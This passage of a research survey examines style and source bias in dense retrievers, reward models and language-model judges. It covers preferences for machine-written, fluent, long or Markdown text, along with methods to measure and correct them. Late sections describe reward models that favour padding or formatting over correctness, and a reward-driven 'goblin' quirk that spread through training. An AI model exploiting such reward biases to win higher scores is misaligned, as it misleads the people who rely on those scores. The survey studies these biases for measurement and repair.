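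| AugTriever TQGen+, NQ320K | −95.6 | +7.4 | +46.4 | +16.1 |
| AugTriever All, SciFact | +8.4 | −71.4 | −10.2 | −54.8 |
| AugTriever All, NQ320K | −91.3 | −5.3 | +32.6 | −3.6 |

Before relevance training, the models did not share a preference. Contriever starts from BERT and averages its token vectors, as the gradient argument requires, but it favoured human text in both collections. Its preference reversed after training on MS MARCO.

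The reversal in SciFact comes from only 300 questions. Contriever originally ranked a relevant human version first for 83 of them and a relevant machine version first for 68. After training on MS MARCO, the numbers were 72 and 93. Neither difference is significant by itself. In NQ320K, which has 7,830 questions, the numbers went from about 1,840 human and 1,535 machine to 2,028 and 2,545, a change far too large to be chance.

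Results for the other three models are less reliable because training on MS MARCO damaged them. For AugTriever TQGen+, NDCG for the top five human versions in SciFact fell from 39.1 to 6.7. The −75.9 in the table comes from 29 questions, 9 with a human version first and 20 with a machine version first. Three of the eight results also moved away from machine text, so MS MARCO does not "consistently" shift rankings towards it.

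Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with training that did improve the models. They trained three models on MS MARCO and tested them on 14 *Cocktail* datasets. The models were Contriever, E5 and SimCSE, the last of which had learned from unlabelled sentences. Of the 42 results, 34 moved towards machine text. All eight exceptions had favoured machine text from the start, as had the three in Xion and Nejdl's experiment. After training, 38 of the 42 results favoured machine text, mostly moderately. Training on MS MARCO therefore seems to replace varied preferences with a mild one for machine text. This also fits the fluency test, where SBERT, the control without relevance training, had no preference.

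Five other retrievers with relevance training favoured machine text in all 14 datasets, but embedding models trained for many purposes did not. BGE, one of these embedding models, averages −0.01 and Dragon+ averages −0.10, though they rank about equally well, with an average NDCG@5 of 0.60 and 0.59. This is a counterexample to Wang and colleagues' argument, based on their gradient result, that better ranking brings stronger source bias.

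E5 is harder to classify because the results conflict. Its finished version was trained partly on MS MARCO. Xion and Nejdl found that it favoured machine text in NQ320K (−29.4), whereas Huang and colleagues found that it favoured human text in *Cocktail*'s version of Natural Questions (+0.153). The two papers used different measures and collections, but neither explains the disagreement.

Xion and Nejdl also tested perplexity using the retriever itself to measure it. They attached BERT's word-predicting layer to each retriever and checked whether the more predictable text in each human and machine pair also had the higher relevance score. On SciFact, it did in 42.2% of pairs for the original Contriever and 46.1% for the version trained on MS MARCO, compared with 50% expected by chance. With about 300 pairs, the second figure is not significantly different from chance, and the first is slightly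 but significantly below it.

This counts against perplexity as the explanation, but relevance training changes the encoder, so the attached layer may no longer fit it. Wang and colleagues had built the same combination of encoder and layer and found that retrievers with lower perplexity generally ranked better, with Contriever the exception. The combination may be a poor measure of predictability for that model.

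### Where the difference enters the training data

Relevance training can teach a preference for predictable text only if the passages marked relevant are more predictable than the others. Huang and colleagues found that MS MARCO passages marked relevant to at least one training question had a lower perplexity than the rest of the collection, by 0.21 standard deviations. If the values followed a normal distribution, a random marked passage would be more predictable than a random unmarked one about 56% of the time. Marked passages also used slightly rarer words, by 0.05 standard deviations. Machine text differs from human text in the same two ways, by 0.27 and 0.15 standard deviations.

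So the marked passages do differ in style, as they would if editors preferred text that reads well. But the comparison covers the whole collection rather than the ten passages an editor saw for each question, so the difference could also arise because some questions attract better-written pages.

Huang and colleagues then show how training can turn such a difference into a score. Contrastive training, the usual method for dense retrievers, asks the model to pick the marked passage out of a group. The other passages in the group are called negatives. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the best possible score is

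s(q, d) = log [ p₊(d | q) / p₋(d | q) ] + C(q)

where p₊ is the probability of drawing d as the marked passage, p₋ is the probability of drawing it as a negative, and C(q) is the same for every document. If m is the content of a document and a its style, the logarithm splits into two parts:

log [ p₊(m | q) / p₋(m | q) ] + log [ p₊(a | q, m) / p₋(a | q, m) ]

The second part is a bonus for style. Suppose that among passages with the same content, 60% of the marked ones and 50% of the negatives are fluent. A fluent passage then gets log(0.6 / 0.5) = +0.18 and a clumsy one gets log(0.4 / 0.5) = −0.22, a difference of 0.41. If 60% of the negatives are fluent too, both values are zero. The bonus therefore depends as much on the share of negatives that are fluent as on the share of fluent passages among those the editors marked.

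The formula requires passages that differ in style but have the same content, but the measurements compare passages with different content. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that other factors may vary along with style, and they call relevance training a plausible contributor, not the sole cause.

Evidence from outside MS MARCO is mixed. DPR, a dense retriever trained only on Natural Questions, favoured machine text in all 14 datasets, with an average of −0.263. Yet Xion and Nejdl's four models came to favour human text after training on NQ320K, which uses the same questions. The difference may come from the negatives used in training. DPR's included unmarked passages that BM25 had ranked highly, while Xion and Nejdl don't describe searching for negatives in this way. They also tested their models on the collection used in training, so the models may have favoured wording from their training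 passages. This would explain why Contriever went from +96.4 to −49.7 when those passages were machine-written.

### What researchers have found inside ranking models

Another way to find the source of a preference is to trace how a model computes its score. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2026) does this for three cross-encoders on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text. In the early and middle layers, some attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) link identical words in the query and the document. Heads in later layers link words with related meanings. The query's tokens gather this information, and only the last few layers pass it to the token that produces the score. The smallest model, MiniLM, seems to rely on signs that a document is not relevant.

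*Probing Ranking LLMs* looked for known ranking features in four large language models fine-tuned on MS MARCO. A probe is a small regression trained to predict a feature from the model's internal activations. The probes recovered the number of query words a document contains, but not its BM25 score.

Both studies deal mainly with how models match a query to a document, whereas a model could favor predictable text whatever the query is. A tester could probe a model for perplexity in the same way. A successful probe would show only that the model encodes perplexity, because models encode many things that don't affect their output. To show that this information contributes to the preference, the tester would have to remove it and check whether the preference shrinks.

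### Correcting the scores

The first remedy for source bias, from Dai and colleagues, was a constraint added to the training objective. Wang and colleagues' method, Causal Diagnosis and Correction (CDC), leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its scores:

1. Take 128 training questions, each with a relevant human passage, and have a language model rewrite the passages.
2. Score both versions of each passage and measure their perplexity.
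3. Calculate β₂ from the differences.
4. For a new question, take the ten best candidates and replace each score with R(q, d) − β₂ · perplexity(d).

Since β₂ is normally negative, the last step raises the scores of unpredictable text. Wang and colleagues estimated β₂ on TREC Deep Learning 2019 and applied it to three test sets. The results are averages over six retrievers, with the sign of Relative Δ ignored. Both measures use the top three results.

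| Test set | Relative Δ before | Relative Δ after | NDCG before | NDCG after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC Deep Learning 2019 | 28.5 | 11.7 | 73.5 | 73.6 |
| TREC-COVID | 54.1 | 24.2 | 61.5 | 59.5 |
| SCIDOCS | 8.4 | 19.0 | 12.8 | 12.3 |

The method more than halves the bias on two test sets with little average loss of accuracy, though a plain BERT retriever lost 7.8 points on TREC-COVID. On SCIDOCS, it more than doubles the bias and reverses its direction. TAS-B's bias, for example, goes from −1.9 to +23.5. The correction uses TAS-B's β₂ from TREC Deep Learning 2019, −0.96, which is far too large in magnitude for SCIDOCS, where the estimate would be −0.39.

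A successful correction doesn't prove that perplexity causes the preference, because subtracting points for anything more common in machine text would also help human text. The correction may also favor shuffled words and spam, which can be very unpredictable and would then gain more points than ordinary human prose. Applying it only to the top ten candidates limits this problem, provided the model keeps such text out of the top ten.

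### Choosing different negatives

If the style bonus comes from a difference between marked passages and negatives, training should use negatives that resemble the marked passages in style. Huang and colleagues trained BERT retrievers on MS MARCO with four kinds of negatives:

| Negatives | Average ΔNDSR@5 | Average NDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Passages marked relevant to other questions in the same training batch | −0.023 | 0.475 |
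| The same, plus one high-ranking unmarked passage per question | −0.097 | 0.493 |
| One high-ranking unmarked passage per question | −0.109 | 0.487 |
| The passage BM25 ranks highest among those marked relevant to other questions | −0.023 | 0.478 |

The second row is the standard recipe. Replacing its unmarked passages with marked ones reduces the average preference by about three quarters and ranking quality by 3 to 4%. The last row shows that searching for difficult negatives doesn't itself cause the bias, since BM25 also searches for them there.

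Part of the improvement comes from positive and negative results cancelling out. If the sign is ignored, the average bias across three training runs roughly halved, from 0.085 to 0.099 with the standard recipe to 0.041 to 0.053 with negatives from the same batch. On TREC-COVID, a preference of −0.182 for machine text remained.

The loss of accuracy also varies between collections. With negatives from the same batch, NDCG was unchanged on MS MARCO, at 0.629, but fell from 0.418 to 0.350 on Touché, a collection of arguments. Removing the style bonus may itself explain some of the loss, because the bonus helps in some collections. The method requires retraining, so it suits developers better than companies that use a finished model.

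### Removing a direction from the vectors

Huang and colleagues' other method needs no retraining. For each passage, they subtract the human version's vector from the machine version's. The differences vary between passages, but their averages point in similar directions across datasets and retrievers. These averages also point in a similar direction to the average difference between marked passages and negatives.

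To apply the method to a collection, they average the differences for 1,100 pairs from other collections and scale the result to length 1, which gives a direction n. They then replace each passage vector v with

v′ = v − ⟨v, n⟩ · n

where ⟨v, n⟩ is the dot product, the amount of v that lies along n. The new score is ⟨q, v⟩ − ⟨v, n⟩ · ⟨q, n⟩. A passage therefore loses points if both its vector and the query's lie along the machine direction. These are the average ΔNDSR@5 values over 14 datasets. The last column is recalculated from the individual results.

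| Model | Before | After | After, ignoring the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | −0.106 | −0.014 | 0.041 |
| RetroMAE | −0.099 | −0.039 | 0.044 |
| coCondenser | −0.104 | −0.055 | 0.056 |
| Dragon+ | −0.099 | −0.067 | 0.067 |
| TAS-B | −0.115 | −0.071 | 0.071 |

ANCE seems to lose 87% of its bias, but on SciFact the bias reverses and gets larger, going from −0.025 to +0.095. Ignoring the sign, the reduction is about 61%. In a comparison on five datasets, this method left 51% of the original bias and CDC left 65%. The direction also reduced the bias in 23 of 25 cases on text from a different language model, Qwen3-32B.

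Huang and colleagues give no accuracy figures for this method. It probably loses some accuracy, because the direction they remove is similar to the one that separates marked passages from negatives. The difference between marked passages and negatives is partly style, but it may also include information about relevance.

The same steps would work for fluency. A tester could average the vector differences between learners' sentences and their corrections in part of JFLEG, remove that direction, and rerun the fluency test on the rest. A large drop in the preference would show that the direction carries it. Cross-encoders have no separate document vector, so the tester would have to change their internal activations instead.

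### Testing again after a repair

A repair can seem to work because the test uses the same kind of text as the repair. Wang and colleagues estimated β₂ from Llama 2 rewrites, then applied the correction to text from other language models. Their BERT retriever had almost no preference between human text and Mistral rewrites (+0.7), but the correction created a preference of +13.1 for human text. The retest therefore needs machine text from several language models, and it should exclude any pairs used in the repair.

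Human-written pairs like those in JFLEG remain the better test of a fluency repair, but the tester has to recalculate δ first. Removing a direction can shrink the gaps between all of a model's scores. If every gap halves and the tester keeps the old δ, many differences will fall below the threshold and the preference will seem to weaken, even though the rankings haven't changed. The tester should again report the counts of positive, neutral and negative effects with the pair score.

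The tester should also repeat the repair with a random direction or with perplexity values shuffled between documents, which disturbs the scores without targeting the preference. If this reduces the pair score as much as the real repair does, the improvement comes from added noise. If the repair involves retraining, the tester should train several copies with different random seeds, because two copies trained the same way can differ by as much as the repair's intended effect.

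Accuracy should be tested separately, both on a benchmark and on pairs in which the more fluent text is less relevant. A good repair should make the model rank a clumsy correct answer above a polished vague one more often than before. It should also mostly preserve the model's preference for intact passages over shuffled ones, because a model that no longer distinguishes the two has probably lost information it needs to recognise relevance.

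## Running the same test on reward models and language-model judges

Developers of language models also use models to score texts. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, then scores new answers. A judge is a large language model that compares two answers and picks the better one. Either can favour fluent or formal text, and the same test works on both with a few changes.

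| | Ranking model | Reward model | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | search query | user's prompt | user's prompt and instructions for judging |
| Texts | two documents, one at a time | two answers, usually one at a time | two answers together |
| Output | ranking score | reward | "first", "second" or "tie" |
| Small differences | threshold δ from ranked lists | threshold from another source | the "tie" option |
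| Order of the texts | no effect | usually no effect | can change the verdict |

### Prompts, thresholds and order

Borrowed pairs often lack a prompt, just as they lack a query. GYAFC doesn't include the forum questions, but a tester can trace them on Yahoo Answers, as MacAvaney and colleagues did, and use them as prompts. The learners' sentences in JFLEG don't answer any question. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) had the same problem with pairs of tweets in *Rejected Dialects*. They left the prompt empty and acknowledge that the effect on the scores is unclear.

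The threshold needs a new source because a reward model has no collection of documents to rank. Many reward models learn under the Bradley–Terry model, which converts a difference in reward into the probability that people prefer the first answer:

P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(r₁ − r₂)])

The tester can set δ by choosing the lowest probability that counts as a preference. If that is 60%, δ is log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. The 60% threshold is arbitrary, so it's worth trying others.

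This doesn't work for reward models trained to reproduce numerical ratings, because their scores are not log odds. The tester can instead have a language model write, say, 64 answers to each of several hundred ordinary prompts, treat these as the ranked list, and use the median gap between the best and second-best reward as δ. Instead of using a threshold, Mire and colleagues report Cohen's d, an effect size that divides the average difference by a standard deviation.

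Tests of a judge need to control for the order of the answers. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compares several ways of reducing judges' biases, including asking twice with the answers swapped and recording a tie if the two verdicts disagree. The study's five judges hardly favoured either position when given two identical answers (at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to +1).

Swapping the order of the answers is still necessary. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, the average position score for overall quality was +0.12 in favour of the first answer, and only 70.3% of verdicts were consistent across both orders. Position may matter more between different answers of similar quality than between identical ones, for which a tie is the obvious verdict. *PRIMEAPE* also includes some much smaller judges.

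Recording disagreements between the two orders as ties can hide a real style preference when position bias is strong. Suppose a judge favours both the first position and answers with bullet points. It will choose the answer with bullet points in both orders only if that preference outweighs its position bias. Otherwise it will choose whichever answer comes first, and the result will be recorded as a tie.

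Length should be checked too, because a rewrite can easily double the length of an answer. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) keeps only pairs in which the rejected answer is at most twice as long as the chosen one, except when it tests for length bias. Length could still have a considerable effect within that limit.

### Formatting, length, jargon and dialect

Soumik's style pairs present the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, the markup for headings, bold text and lists. The bias score is the share of pairs where the judge prefers Markdown minus the share where it prefers prose, so it works like the pair score. Averaged over both orders of presentation, it was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 and +0.10 for GPT-4o.

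Two people judged 30 of the pairs and chose Markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. With so few pairs, the human figure could easily be off by ten points or more, so the difference from the human figure is clear for the judges near 97% but less certain for those near 73%.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested four reward models and three language-model judges on about 100 prompts for each of five features. They made the pairs with Reber and colleagues' method of rewriting a text twice, and three people voted on each pair. The reward models chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people. They chose the answer full of jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people.

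When the jargon results are converted to pair scores without a threshold, the reward models score −0.05 and people score −0.58. The models' near-zero score means they penalize jargon far less than people do. Since the models are supposed to predict people's choices, zero is the wrong target here.

The reward models also chose answers with lists or other structure 89.5% of the time, and people chose them at roughly the same rate. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the models' training data, people had picked the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had structure. A model needs no minimum score difference to prefer one answer, so a model that learned even a small bonus for structure could pick the structured answer almost every time when the answers are otherwise the same.

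*PRIMEAPE* suggests that pairs can come from answers people have already rated as equally good, with no rewriting needed. When people called a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. Longer answers may differ in other ways, such as containing more detail, so this is weaker evidence about length than a controlled rewrite.

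Expressions of doubt can also lower a reward. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of answers and scored them with five reward models. When the correct answer began with this phrase, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the confident one, although the hedged one is less misleading.

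Of these studies, Mire and colleagues' comes closest to a dataset transfer test. They gave 17 reward models pairs of texts in African American Language and mainstream English. In one set, software had translated mainstream answers into the dialect. All 17 models favoured the mainstream version, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03. The other set had 2,365 borrowed pairs, mostly tweets, in which people had translated the dialect into mainstream English. On these pairs, six models significantly favoured mainstream English, nine favoured the dialect and two had no significant preference.

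The originals are in mainstream English in the first set and in the dialect in the second, so a preference for unedited text would fit much of the pattern. Unnatural machine translations and the empty prompts could also have contributed. Running only the first set would have made the bias look more uniform than it is.

When the prompt was in the dialect too, all 17 models still gave higher rewards to mainstream answers, whereas most of the dense retrievers in *Writing Style Matters* switched to documents in the style of the question. However, the prompts and dialect answers were machine translations, so the same doubt applies.

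### When style outweighs correctness

A preference between two equally good answers may only be a tie-breaker. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested whether a change of form reverses a reward model's choice between a good answer and a bad one, which would be more serious. They applied 28 kinds of change, from paraphrases to typing errors, to the answer pairs in RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models.

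In RewardBench's maths problems, format was an accidental proxy for correctness. Every correct solution gave its result in a box and every wrong one gave it under the heading "Answer", so the benchmark could not reveal whether a reward model relied on the format. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%.

RM-Bench builds such conflicts in deliberately. As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes it, each answer exists in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. Pairing every style of the better answer with every style of the worse one gives nine combinations:

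- In three easy combinations, the better answer is also the more elaborate one.
- In three normal combinations, the styles match.
- In three hard combinations, the worse answer is the more elaborate one.

A reward model that favours elaborate text is more accurate on the easy combinations and less accurate on the hard ones. The difference between the two accuracies therefore measures how often style outweighs quality in its scores, which a pair score can't measure.

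Fein and colleagues ran a similar test with school maths problems. Each problem had a correct solution of about 171 words, a wrong one of about 184 and a padded correct one of about 477. An older reward model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance at choosing between the two short solutions, but it usually preferred the padded correct one to the wrong one. Several newer reward models showed the opposite bias, choosing the wrong solution more often when the correct one was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove a preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

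Training on paraphrases can make reward models less sensitive to form. Wu and colleagues penalized a model during training for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently. On ordinary chat prompts, the applicable changes then reduced accuracy by 7.9 percentage points instead of 15.3. However, accuracy on the unchanged pairs also fell, from 93.6% to 90.5%. Most of the improvement was on changes other than paraphrasing, so the model had learned to do more than ignore rewording.

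### Grading answers and rating passages

Embedding models can grade answers as well as retrieve text. The model turns an answer and a reference answer into vectors, and their similarity is the correctness score. *Writing Style Matters* tested this with answers from four language models, using only answers that people had marked as correct. An unbiased grader should have scored all four models about equally.

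Most of the embedding models gave higher scores to FlanT5, whose answers were the shortest, and lower scores to Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. For a question about a film's title, the reference answer and FlanT5's answer were both just "Fifty Pills", while GPT-3.5 wrote a full sentence containing the title. These embedding models therefore favour the style of some language models over others, probably because it matches the terse reference answers. The result doesn't show a preference for machine text over human text.

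Multilingual-e5 graded the four models most evenly, with a standard deviation of only 0.03 across their average scores. It was also one of the retrievers with a strong preference for clear, simple documents, so a preference in one task need not carry over to another. But the spread could also be small because multilingual-e5 gives similar scores to everything. Comparing the spread with the typical gap between its scores for correct and incorrect answers would settle this.

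Judges can also behave differently when the task changes. In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 human-written passages from each of Natural Questions and MS MARCO and had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 rewrite them. Both models then rated the passages from 1 to 5. When asked about general quality, GPT-3.5 gave the human passages from Natural Questions an average of 4.00 and its own rewrites 4.13. Llama 2 gave them 3.70 and its own rewrites 3.94.

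Chen and colleagues then asked the models how suitable each passage was for answering a given question. GPT-3.5's gap on Natural Questions shrank to 0.07 and was no longer significant, but Llama 2's grew from 0.24 to 0.56. On MS MARCO, Llama 2's gap shrank from 0.37 to 0.23.

Finally, the models had to answer a question from two passages, one human-written and one machine-written, and cite the passage they had used. They cited their own rewrite between 41% and 59% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. The order of the passages mattered more. GPT-3.5 cited the first passage in over 70% of these cases. The title's "not biased" therefore fits the answering task reasonably well, but not Llama 2's suitability ratings. The passage a model cites may also not be the one that influenced its answer.

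The neutral result did not hold for all machine text. In a smaller test with passages that a language model had written directly from the question and its answer, GPT-3.5 preferred the machine-written passages in 86% of cases on Natural Questions and 75% on MS MARCO. These passages fit the question more closely, so GPT-3.5 may have preferred them for their relevance rather than because a machine wrote them.

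### Why a small preference matters more

A search engine ranks documents that already exist and shows several of them, so a reader can skip a polished but useless result. A reward model, however, often picks the only answer the user will see. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. The larger n is, the more likely it is that at least one answer has a feature the reward model slightly prefers.

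Suppose that

reward = quality + w × style

where quality and style are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution across the candidate answers. The reward then has a standard deviation of √(1 + w²). If mₙ is the expected maximum of n standard normal values, the highest reward averages √(1 + w²) · mₙ. An answer with reward r has an expected style of w · r / (1 + w²) and an expected quality of r / (1 + w²), so the selected answer has

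expected style = w / √(1 + w²) · mₙ

expected quality = 1 / √(1 + w²) · mₙ

With w = 0.3, the results in standard deviations are:

| n | mₙ | Gain in quality | Gain in style | Gain in quality if w were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 2.24 | 0.67 | 2.34 |

With 64 candidates, the selected answer has on average more of the style than about 75% of ordinary answers. Yet two equally good answers whose style differs by one standard deviation would differ in reward by only 0.3. If rewards are log odds, that is a 57% preference, which a tester using a 60% threshold would count as neutral. The tester can therefore find no preference in the pairs and still see a marked change in the selected answers.

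The loss of quality is only about 4% for either n, because quality varies more than the style bonus. When the candidates are about equally good, selection depends mostly on style. If the standard deviation of quality is 0.3 instead of 1, best-of-64 selection raises style by 1.66 and quality by only 0.50.

The factor w / √(1 + w²) is also the correlation between reward and style, which researchers can measure. Across the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, the absolute correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt averaged 0.10. By the formula, best-of-64 selection would change length by about 0.23 standard deviations. Removing the length direction from the models' internal activations reduced the correlation to 0.04. A similar correction on maths problems raised the accuracy of best-of-64 selection from 62.1% to 62.8%, about as small a gain as the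 calculation would suggest.

Training can add to the effect. If developers fine-tune the language model on the selected answers, its average style moves towards theirs, and the next round of selection starts from that new average. Each round may add less than the last, because the answers become more alike.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's responses 175% more often after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the increase to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. It compared answers to the same problem with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", and in 76.2% of the datasets the reward tended to be higher for answers with the words. This is essentially a paired test, although the answers could also differ in other ways.

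Only 2.5% of responses used the Nerdy personality, but they contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", making the word about 78 times as frequent there as in other responses. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the personality. OpenAI suggests that the pattern spread further when developers reused the model's answers as training examples. GPT-5.5 started training before the company found the cause, and it showed the same pattern.

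### Style as part of what people want

A reward model has a broader purpose than a ranking model. People may want fluent, well-organised answers, and a reward model is partly meant to predict that preference. The prompt may also ask for a style, such as a formal letter or an explanation for a child, so a fixed preference for or against any one style would be wrong.

The best-of-n calculation can take this into account. Let v be the weight that people themselves give to the style, so that the value of an answer is quality + v × style. Selection by the reward model then raises value by

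(1 + v · w) / √(1 + w²) · mₙ

while a perfect reward model would raise it by √(1 + v²) · mₙ. With w = 0.3, nothing is lost if v is also 0.3. If people don't care about the style, the loss is the 4% found above. If they dislike it as much as the model likes it (v = −0.3), the loss is about 17%. A preference for lists, which people share, is therefore much less of a problem than an equally strong one for padding that people dislike.

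Human votes are an imperfect standard for v. Bharadwaj and colleagues' agreement rate for length implies that all three voters agreed on only about 16% of the pairs with a clear majority. When a reward model's ranking differs from a two-to-one vote, it may match the preference of a large minority of users.

Users may also not want a chatbot to answer in their own dialect, even if a tester assumes that would be fair. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Finch and colleagues in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used it as less desirable than one using standard English. Mire and colleagues want speakers of the dialect to have a say in how such systems respond. A paired test can measure which dialect a reward model favours, but finding out which one users want requires asking them.
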